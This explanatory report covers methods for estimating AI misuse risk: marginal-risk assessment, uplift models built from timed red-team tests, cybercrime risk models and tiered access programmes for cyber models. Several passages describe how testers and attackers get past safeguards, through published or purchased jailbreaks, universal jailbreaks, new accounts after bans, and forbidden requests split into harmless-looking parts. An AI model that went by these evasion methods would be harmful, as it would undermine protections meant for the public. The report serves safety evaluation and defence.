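The two cases differ at the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had automated the search for vulnerabilities with an open model. For images, they found clear evidence of harm. People could fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person and share the result, which others with little skill could then use.

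The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond. Language models can help defenders as well as attackers, for example by extending a fuzzer's coverage, and defenders have better access to their own systems. Image models are harder to contain because many run on a phone or a laptop. Kapoor and colleagues thought it unrealistic to stop the models from spreading, but supported a crackdown on versions made specifically for this abuse.

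Last, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. The vulnerability analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. On this basis Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for vulnerability searches and considerable for intimate images. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies had incomplete analysis, though they say this doesn't mean those studies were wrong.

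The vulnerability finding dates from February 2024, well before the AI Security Institute found in tests that the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones at hacking. The assumption about defenders' access also needs checking, because by the time of Claude Mythos 5 companies had to arrange that access. Tests of ability don't measure how many criminals use open models, so they don't establish that the marginal risk is now high.

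The finding about images is less outdated, because nobody can take back the models people have already downloaded. However, an assessor in the European Union would now count the December 2026 ban on systems for making such images among the existing defences.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models don't systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models. The choice of comparison also matters. If each release adds slightly to what was possible before and is compared only with the one before it, every assessment can accurately report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps rising. An assessor can guard against this by also using a fixed baseline, such as what the same person could do with a search engine and no AI.

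Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps don't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't cover unforeseen dangers. A finding of low marginal risk is therefore not enough to decide whether to release a model.

### One model in three deployments

The table describes three invented deployments of one model. The tutor is the biology app, now sold to a school. The security agent looks for weaknesses in the computer systems of clients who have hired a security firm to test them. With the bare API, customers send requests directly to the model and build whatever they like.

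| | School tutor | Security-testing agent | Bare API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer questions on the biology syllabus | Find weaknesses in clients' systems, with their permission | Whatever each customer chooses |
| Intended users | 2,000 pupils | 20 employees of one firm | Software developers |
| Other likely users | Siblings, friends with a shared password | An employee working off the books, someone with a stolen login | Customers' own users, people with stolen access keys |
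| Who could be harmed | Pupils, parents, teachers | Owners and users of any system the agent can reach | Potentially anyone |
| What it can do | Write text, with no files, network access or fine-tuning | Run code, read files, probe and attack systems over a network | Write text and call any tools the customer connects, with fine-tuning if the provider offers it |
| Expected volume | 20,000 questions per school day | A few jobs a day, each with thousands of actions | Anything up to the account's limit |
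| Existing defences | Teachers, school rules, email filters | Clients' security teams, contracts, computer crime law | Depends on the target |
| One misuse path | A pupil has it write cruel messages about a classmate and posts them elsewhere | An employee aims it at a company that never agreed to a test | A gang builds a program that sends personalised scam messages |
| Where the system helps | Writing | Finding a weakness, breaking in, copying data | Writing, plus sending if the gang connects an email tool |
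| What the actor would use otherwise | Their own words | Free hacking tools and their own skill | Another model, or a standard template |

Following one misuse across the columns shows how they differ. Someone who wants to break into a company's network could ask the tutor for code, but would have to run it elsewhere, work out why it failed and come back with more questions. The security agent could do most of the job by itself. The firm knows all 20 of its intended users by name, so misuse is more likely to come from a stolen login or a dishonest employee than from an anonymous stranger. An API customer could build something close to the security agent, and the provider might not know until it looked at the traffic.

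Several cells in the API column are nearly blank because a bare API can serve many use cases, and the provider can't describe its purpose or its victims in advance. Filling those cells with guesses would be a mistake. The provider can ask each customer for a description, as OpenAI once did, or allow only certain uses and describe those. Otherwise it has to assess the most harmful use that its safeguards would let through.

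### Where descriptions go wrong

The most common shortcut is to list only the intended users. A description of the tutor that mentions only the 2,000 pupils makes the service look safer than it is, because the school can't tell who is typing. The problem would get worse if the firm offered the public a free trial, because anyone with an email address could then use the tutor, even though the pupils would still be the intended users.

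Vague words for capabilities cause similar trouble. "Connected to the school's systems" could mean that the tutor can read a timetable or that it can email every parent. The description should name each action the system can take and say whether a person must approve it first.

Even an accurate description goes out of date. When Rohrer asked for more capacity, people were already using Project December for purposes that its original chatbot would not have suggested. A provider can require a new assessment after certain changes, such as a new tool, a different group of users, a more capable model or a sharp rise in volume. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends such explicit triggers for open-weight models, because a comparison made at release can't establish how much harm people will do with a model later.

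Suppose the school asks the firm to let the tutor send progress reports to parents. The firm connects it to the contact list and an email account but doesn't update the description. A fraudster previously had to find the parents' addresses and email them from an outside account, but now needs only one teacher's password to message them through the tutor.

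## Estimating how much misuse a deployment adds

A list of misuse paths identifies the steps where a deployment could help someone cause harm. To judge whether the deployment's safeguards are good enough, an assessor also has to estimate how much harm the deployment would add. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much having the AI system increases a person's chance of causing harm or the amount of harm they cause.

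Most testing before launch doesn't measure uplift. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises end as soon as a tester gets harmful content out of the model, and the reports rarely compare that with what a motivated person could do using an ordinary web search. A reader who learns that testers got past a filter in six hours still doesn't know whether six hours of work would deter anyone who meant to do harm.

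*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one detailed method for estimating how much misuse a deployment adds. In the paper, a hypothetical developer times how long testers need to get round a deployment's safeguards, then estimates how many attackers would be willing to spend that long. The paper includes a simulation but no measurements of a real product.

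The estimate assumes the attacker is a novice working alone, with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards some large-scale harm. The estimate also assumes that earlier tests have shown the model would be a real help to this person if it had no safeguards.

### Testing the safeguards before launch

Experts on the chosen harm first write a set of requests that the attacker would need answered. The set should cover each stage of the misuse path, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would use. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, because they might tune the filters to them.

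Some of the requests may be too dangerous to show to testers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that imitating an attacker realistically can be dangerous or unethical, for example if it means trying to make a volatile substance. Clymer and colleagues let the developer substitute safer requests if it can show that its safeguards block them as thoroughly as the real ones.

The developer then pays people to get the requests answered. Some are contractors with a record of evading safeguards, who receive a wage, plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk. Others are members of the public, who earn money only for the requests they get answered. None of them should own shares in the company, since shareholders could profit from a launch that their testing might delay. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, because bored testers stop looking for new attacks.

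Testers can use whatever a novice could, including other AI models, published jailbreaks and a budget for buying jailbreaks on black markets. They can also start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker often couldn't do. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent evading the safeguards. The developer combines these curves and extends the trend past the end of the test.

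Account bans need a separate test. If the developer kept banning its testers, they would have less time to look for jailbreaks and the results would be erratic. So in the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team determines the size of the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. For example, if a replacement account takes two days to get, a tester who would have been banned five times has ten days added. Experts estimate the time for methods that the team can't legally try.

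The hypothetical developer also retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found. A tester who finds a good jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the next update, whereas a real attacker might need only a few answers that day. To correct for this, the developer also runs an update whenever a tester has had three requests answered.

### From evasion time to added harm

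The uplift model converts these times into an estimate of risk. It needs several other quantities, which experts estimate with the help of tests of the model's abilities:

- *a*, the number of attempts a year.
- *D*, the average damage from a successful attempt.
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of how long attackers spend on an attempt.
- p_none(t), the chance of success after time *t* with no assistant.
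- p_pre(t), the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards.
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day with that unguarded assistant.

The safeguard test supplies *E*(*r*), the total time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. It is a random variable, because some people are better at this than others. The uplift of the guarded assistant is the risk with it minus the risk without any assistant:

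U = R(post) − R(none)

Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success:

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integrals run over every possible length of attempt and give more weight to common lengths. The paper's printed formula for R(none) integrates p_pre, the curve for the unguarded assistant. This must be a mistake, because R(none) is the risk when nobody deploys the assistant. The paper defines p_none for that case but never uses it in a formula.

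The remaining curve, p_post, comes from shifting the unguarded one:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs *r* answers to reach a certain point. This takes *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded assistant and *E*(*r*) days more with safeguards, after which the attacker has the same chance of success. The safeguards therefore delay the work without making any stage of it impossible, and they reduce risk to the extent that people give up before they finish.

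### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. There are 100 attempts a year, and evading the safeguards triples the time an attempt needs.

| Attacker stops after | Attempts a year | Chance with no assistant | Chance with unguarded assistant | Chance with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 1.3% |
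| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.13** | **0.86** | **0.16** |

The last column follows from the shift. Three months with the guarded assistant gets someone as far as one month with the unguarded one, so the chance is 0.1%. Twelve months gets them as far as four, so the chance in the example is 1.3%. One month is equivalent to only about ten days, which is too short to count as an attempt.

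The bottom row is the sum of each chance multiplied by the number of attempts. For the unguarded assistant, that is 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.86 expected successes a year. The unguarded assistant adds 0.73 to the 0.13 expected without it, while the guarded assistant adds 0.03, so the safeguards remove about 96% of the added risk. If each success did $100 million of damage, they would reduce the expected added damage from $73 million a year to $3 million.

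The result depends heavily on the few people who keep going for a year. They make 10% of the attempts but account for about 80% of the expected successes against the guarded assistant. If 20 people kept going for a year and only 50 stopped after a month, the guarded assistant's uplift would double to 0.06. Experts are likely to know least about this group because so few people have ever tried.

The estimate also depends on whether safeguards delay every request or only the first. In the example, every request takes extra time. Suppose instead that an attacker spends a month finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, and then loses no more time. The attacker can then do as much in three months on the guarded assistant as in two on the unguarded one, and as much in twelve as in eleven. If the chances of success after two and eleven months on the unguarded assistant are 0.5%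 and 4.5%, expected successes rise to 0.60 and the safeguards remove only about 36% of the added risk. A test that stopped at the first successful jailbreak wouldn't distinguish these cases. Frequent updates are valuable because they can force the attacker to search for a new jailbreak.

Finally, suppose that a freely available model already raises the baseline from 0.13 to 0.5. The unguarded release now adds 0.36. The guarded release adds nothing, because attackers do better with the free model. (The formula would give −0.34, but attackers can still use the free model after the guarded release.) A product's uplift can therefore be different a year later, even if the product and its safeguards stay the same.

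### The assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model:

1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded assistant, but spend more time on evasion.
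6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from any more.

They acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. The second assumption needs care because an assistant with a reputation for being helpful could attract people who would otherwise never have tried. If the guarded assistant in the example drew 50% more attempts in the same proportions, expected successes would rise from 0.16 to 0.24 and its uplift from 0.03 to 0.11. To account for this, a developer has to use a higher value of *a* for the world with the assistant than for the world without it, since raising *a* in both would also raise the baseline.

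The third assumption is also doubtful, because one person who posts a jailbreak online helps everyone else looking for one. Clymer and colleagues deal with that possibility separately by simulating what happens when the safeguards fail completely.

### What happens when safeguards fail

In the simulation, attackers begin at random times and work towards their goal at the speed the safeguards allow. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak becomes available, after which the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster speed. Clymer and colleagues repeat the simulation many times and record how the expected yearly harm changes.

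With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit. Attempts take a long time, so even a complete failure doesn't lead to many successes the next day. The developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, which leaves a good margin. However, the one-month figure is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and the three-month figure applies only to the settings they chose.

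The simulation makes three assumptions of its own. First, it assumes that the assistant is no more dangerous after the safeguards fail than it would be with no safeguards. Second, it assumes that an attacker's rate of progress depends only on the current chance of success and on which assistant is available. Third, it assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, or when. The third assumption seems the most likely to be wrong, because a jailbreak that makes the news may attract new attackers just when the safeguards are weakest.

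The developer can use the three months only if it notices the failure, so it keeps paying people to attack the safeguards after launch. These people can search for months at a time and have access to the same forums and markets as everyone else. If the estimated risk is approaching the limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the assistant.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

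Clymer and colleagues assemble all this into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't add more expected harm than a stated limit. Three narrower claims support it:

1. The assistant could exceed the limit only through the misuse path that the developer examined.
2. The risk from that path stays below the limit as long as the safeguards and procedures remain in place.
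3. They will remain in place.

The second claim depends on several conditions. The requests must be representative, the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the ones customers face, the testers must be better at evading them than the average novice, and the model must behave in the test as it does in ordinary use.

For many of these conditions, the example's only evidence is "expert assessment". It supports the choice of misuse path, the set of requests, the six assumptions and the numbers that go into the uplift model. A safety case of this kind can't be more reliable than those judgments, but it lets critics find the judgment they disagree with and put in their own number. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn against making every choice as pessimistic as possible, because a method that keeps raising false alarms would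 burden companies for no benefit.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, is easier to apply and less exact. The institute recommends that a developer take five steps: state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The description should cover measures that keep attackers out, measures that stop people with access from getting harmful results, and measures that keep both working over time. The institute also wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or check it.

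These steps don't settle how much evidence is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* later discussed what to measure and where to set the threshold, and presented the safety case as one possible answer. It also mentions that a developer could instead show that its model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards, or focus on strengthening society's defences.

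The five steps would be more useful to a small firm than the full uplift model. The biology tutoring firm could write a rule that nobody may use the tutor to send parents a request for money, pay an outsider to spend a week trying to do so, and repeat the test whenever it adds a tool, but it has no good way to estimate how many fraudsters would try.

Either approach has to rely on limited evidence. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that companies develop and release models so quickly that it is hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on how well they work.

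### Quick harms and models of cybercrime

The method of Clymer and colleagues suits harms that take many requests over weeks or months. Each request gives the safeguards another chance to delay or ban the user, and a long attempt gives the developer time to repair a failure. Neither advantage applies to a fraudster who needs one convincing letter from a school. If evading the filter takes an hour, it delays the fraud by only an hour, and the money may be gone the same day. A promise to fix the problem within a month does little to prevent this. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave quick harms as an open question.

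Misuse is also hard to estimate when people can cause a harm in many different ways. No set of test requests could cover every kind of malicious software, for example. One proposed approach is to test tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work, because people who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

For quick and frequent harms, it makes more sense to count attacks than to follow a single attacker through a long project. Several recent models of cybercrime do this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed, with nine scenarios that range from amateur phishing to state espionage. In each scenario, the expected yearly damage depends on the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a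 successful attack does.

They first estimated these factors for a world with little or no AI, using past cases and intelligence on real attackers. For one ransomware scenario, nine security experts then estimated how the factors would change if an AI system could solve increasingly difficult tasks from two hacking benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes a four-step interview procedure intended to reduce the experts' overconfidence. For the other scenarios, language models prompted to act as experts supplied the estimates.

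The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. No single factor was responsible for the increase across the scenarios. The uplift model changes only the chance of success and holds the number of attempts and the damage per success fixed, so it could miss much of the effect, at least for cybercrime.

The numbers are shaky. In the ransomware scenario, human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. In two scenarios AI seemed to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage. Their four factors also don't account separately for a deployment's safeguards, so the results estimate the risk added by a level of AI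 ability rather than by a particular product.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes the form of access in its estimate of added harm. For each type of attack, it calculates the harm with AI by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. It then multiplies this by an exposure factor for the way the developer releases the model, and subtracts the harm expected without AI. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights, because people can retrain the model and remove its protections.

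The benchmark for the result is the $1 billion damage threshold in California and New York state laws. The match is imperfect because the California law counts property damage from a single incident, while the model adds up damage over a whole year.

The model can't show whether vetting users works, because its exposure factors are the researchers' own assumptions. If restricted access comes out safer, it's because they gave it a lower factor. Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on this point. Timed safeguard tests like those of Clymer and colleagues could replace part of the assumption with a measurement, at least for filters and bans.

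Even the better-supported inputs cover a wide range. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling such uncertainty with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a probability attached to each link. For phishing, the variables include how realistic the messages are, how well the attacker can personalise them, how much of the sending is automatic, and what defences the targets have. An assessor can start with rough guesses and change one of them when new evidence arrives, without redoing the rest. The school in the earlier example could do this after sending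 parents a harmless fake message and counting how many clicked on it.

### Measuring against a rising baseline

All these methods subtract a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. In the invented example, including the free model in the baseline cut the unguarded release's added risk from 0.73 to 0.36. This dependence on the baseline is the basis of a common objection to marginal risk, that total risk can keep rising through small steps.

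Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.1 expected successes a year. Five free models without safeguards are released one after another, and each adds 0.09 to the level before its release. All five pass, but together they raise expected successes from 0.13 to 0.58 a year, more than four times the original level. If the rule had used the world without AI as its baseline, the second model would have failed, with an added risk of 0.18.

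*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could grow exponentially in this way, and rejects comparing each open-weight release only with earlier ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the problem as unresolved.

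Some companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They point out that a regulator would be unlikely to let an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

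The companies reply that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use an equally capable model without them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may relax its safeguards for this reason only if it rigorously confirms that such a rival model exists, judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's May 2025 policy said that the company's own contribution to the risk in such a case would be small, and that it would press the U.S. government to regulate.

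This reply has some merit. If a sixth developer built a model exactly as capable as the fifth developer's, its release would show an added risk of 0.45 measured against a world without AI, and would fail the test. But withholding it wouldn't prevent misuse by anyone who already has the fifth developer's model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also considers marginal risk the better measure in most cases where AI worsens an existing danger, provided the assessor states the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

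For deliberate misuse, though, the reply depends on three conditions from Williams and colleagues. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. If only half the attackers in the invented example knew about the free model, the unguarded release would add a little over 0.5 expected successes a year instead of 0.36. The third condition is the least likely to hold, because two models often have different strengths. If an attacker took the harmless-looking questions to the more capable guarded model and the obviously harmful ones to the free one, the guarded release would add some misuse after all.

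The reply also requires the two models to be about equally capable. In the example, the company's model is better than the free one, so removing its safeguards would add 0.36 however careless the rival had been. A company rarely knows enough about a competitor's model and safeguards to be sure of such a comparison, and it has a commercial reason to reach the answer that suits it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from their rivals, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's share of the risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. If the total were far above what anyone would accept, even a tenth of it could be too much.

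If the sixth developer used a fixed baseline as well as a current one, it would report two figures, 0 against the tools already available and 0.45 against a world without AI. The first figure is the right one for deciding whether to hold back that model. The second should go to whoever can act on all six models at once, such as a regulator or a group of companies with a common limit. They need it early, because they can't recall the five models that people have already downloaded.

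## Deciding who gets access

A vaccine researcher might ask a chatbot which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to stop might ask the same question in the same words. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this example to explain why safeguards based only on a request's text wrongly refuse some researchers and help some attackers, who can break a forbidden request into several that look ordinary.

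Anyone can claim in a chat to work on vaccines. An identity check or a professional certificate is harder to fake. Neither proves that someone means well, but requiring one can leave the provider with far fewer users who mean harm.

Under the rule for blocking a whole category of output, the provider weighs the harm that refusals prevent against the benefits that they also prevent. Checking identities splits users into two groups with different shares of harmful requests, so the provider can apply the rule to each group separately, answering one group and refusing the other.

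In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people each ask for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and 100 of them are criminals. Answering an honest user does 1 unit of good, and answering a criminal does 200 units of harm. Answering everyone would do 9,900 units of good and 20,000 of harm, so without a check the provider should refuse them all. If 60% of the honest users and five of the criminals pass an identity check, answering only those who pass does 5,940 units of good and 1,000 of harm. The check would still be worth having if as many as 29 criminals passed it.

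The same check might be far too weak for a more dangerous ability. If a harmful answer did 10,000 times as much damage as a harmless one did good, the harm from the five criminals would outweigh the benefit to all the honest users. Providers therefore have several access tiers, with stricter checks for more dangerous help. Stricter checks also exclude more honest people, and in this example the basic check already excludes 3,960 of them.

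### Wybitul's access controls

Wybitul proposes that a provider sort sensitive knowledge into content categories, with help from experts in each field, and then choose what verification each category requires. In an example from pathogen biology, anyone can access basic knowledge. Users need to pass an identity check to get protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR, and they need a biosafety certificate to get details of viral surface proteins.

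Sorting knowledge by how often people use it for harm would take some work, because existing risk lists mostly name whole organisms or compounds. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining, cultivating and purifying it, and operating special equipment. Experts would rate the knowledge needed for each of these separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. This approach may not work for some harmful projects, because every piece of knowledge they need also has common harmless uses.

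The system then has to detect when an answer falls into a restricted category. Wybitul considers three ways to do this:

- The provider could train separate models and send each user to the one that matches their clearance. This would be hard to defeat, because the restricted knowledge would be missing from the model, but a provider might need dozens of models.
- One model could keep its restricted knowledge in small "expert modules" and activate them only when needed. The system would check the user's clearance whenever a module became active. An attacker who stopped the module from activating would also lose the knowledge inside it. This design is entirely theoretical.
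- Classifiers could label the answers. Providers already use them, but a classifier is sometimes less capable than the model it checks, because it has to work quickly, and attackers can exploit the difference.

If the classifier's score strongly indicates that an unverified user is about to receive restricted material, the system refuses and shows the user which verification would unlock the answer. If the score is inconclusive, the system can let the model finish its answer, log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before the user sees it. Users who repeatedly break the rules can face tighter restrictions.

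Wybitul estimates that an identity check would have a one-time cost of under $2 per user. To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul imagines a badly tuned system that demands verification for every question about pathogens, and calculates that it would affect only 0.85% of queries. This figure comes from a keyword search of the topics of a million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's Claude. It is an average for the general public, so a microbiologist would face the check far more often. The $2 estimate excludes the biosafety certificate that the riskiest categories would require.

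Nobody has tested the system as a whole, and Wybitul calls it a high-level proposal. The best argument for it doesn't depend on the figures. If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users gain an option and lose nothing. That argument doesn't apply to questions that models now answer freely, such as the one about surface proteins. Restricting those would make it harder to assemble a forbidden answer from ordinary ones, but would also inconvenience people who now get answers without trouble.

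### Giving defenders an advantage

In cybersecurity, developers can use a strategy called differential access, in which they arrange access so that defenders gain more from a model than attackers do. If a developer denied everyone access to a model that was good at hacking, attackers might still get similar abilities from open-weight models or by stealing a closed one, and defenders would have had no chance to prepare.

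The strategy has three options, with more restrictive ones for more dangerous models. Under "promote access", the developer makes the model widely available and may pay or train defenders to use it. This suits models whose abilities are modest or already available in open-weight models. Under "manage access", vetted users get more help than the public. An operating system developer might get the model with minimal safeguards, while a smaller security firm could have it write a test exploit but not plan an attack on a named target.

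"Deny by default" is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a criminal group attack as capably as a well-resourced state. Only a few defenders get access, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. Others can still benefit if those with access test their systems for them.

To choose between the options, a developer can rate the model by its highest score in any area on the UK AI Security Institute's scale of hacking skill, which runs from no ability to the ability of a well-resourced state. The developer then considers which defenders could use the model safely and how many other people depend on them. A water company might badly need the model's help but lack the staff to use it or to keep its login secure. Giving access to the company's software supplier could protect the water company sooner.

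A capability score is only a stand-in for risk, and the right level of access changes over time. A restriction that made sense at launch does less good as open-weight models catch up.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began a form of managed access in February 2026, when it released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may want to either repair the code or attack it. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and security teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

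In April OpenAI added higher tiers and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often and that could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that the company doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI promised to rely on objective criteria such as identity checks, and to automate the decisions over time. But it first gave the new model only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

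OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) demonstrates how responses differ between access tiers. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a set of tools for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers harmless alternatives, such as a program that checks for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When the user asks to run the exploit against a live site, GPT-5.5 refuses even for the verified defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the attack, though the target in the demonstration is a test service. An assessor would therefore need a separate misuse path for each tier, because the first verified tier helps with writing an exploit and the next also helps with using it.

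The preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5 but wasn't meant to be much more capable. In June, OpenAI replaced it with a full version that it says scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of security skills, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Assessors can't rely on tests of the ordinary model to judge the risk of a restricted model that is also more capable.

OpenAI reorganised the programme in August under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for specialists who test systems by attacking them. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

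OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the external filters on security requests, but the model's own training still made it refuse nearly all of these. In Red, the model rarely refuses them, so protection against misuse depends almost entirely on choosing users and monitoring what they do. These rates measure how much each tier allows, but OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for how many malicious applicants it turns away.

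The table gives the arrangement at the end of November 2026, as described by OpenAI.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
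| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue unlocks less on newer models than on older ones. A researcher who passed the checks in August to get help from the best general model now faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue to the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

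Individuals must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity, and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work and may have to supply further evidence. Approval takes effect only when an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular people or projects. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests must also come from internet addresses that the organisation has registered with OpenAI.

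OpenAI also limits use that it can't see. Some business customers have Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. Daybreak approval doesn't include Zero Data Retention, and a project that already has it must set up a separate system, Private Safety Processing, before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### Anthropic's narrower start

In April 2026, a week before OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, Anthropic took an approach closer to denying access by default. Its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the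 Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the number at about 40 and contrasted it with OpenAI's thousands. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The comparison makes OpenAI's access look a little broader than it was, since most of those thousands were getting fewer refusals from ordinary models, and GPT-5.4-Cyber also went to a limited group.

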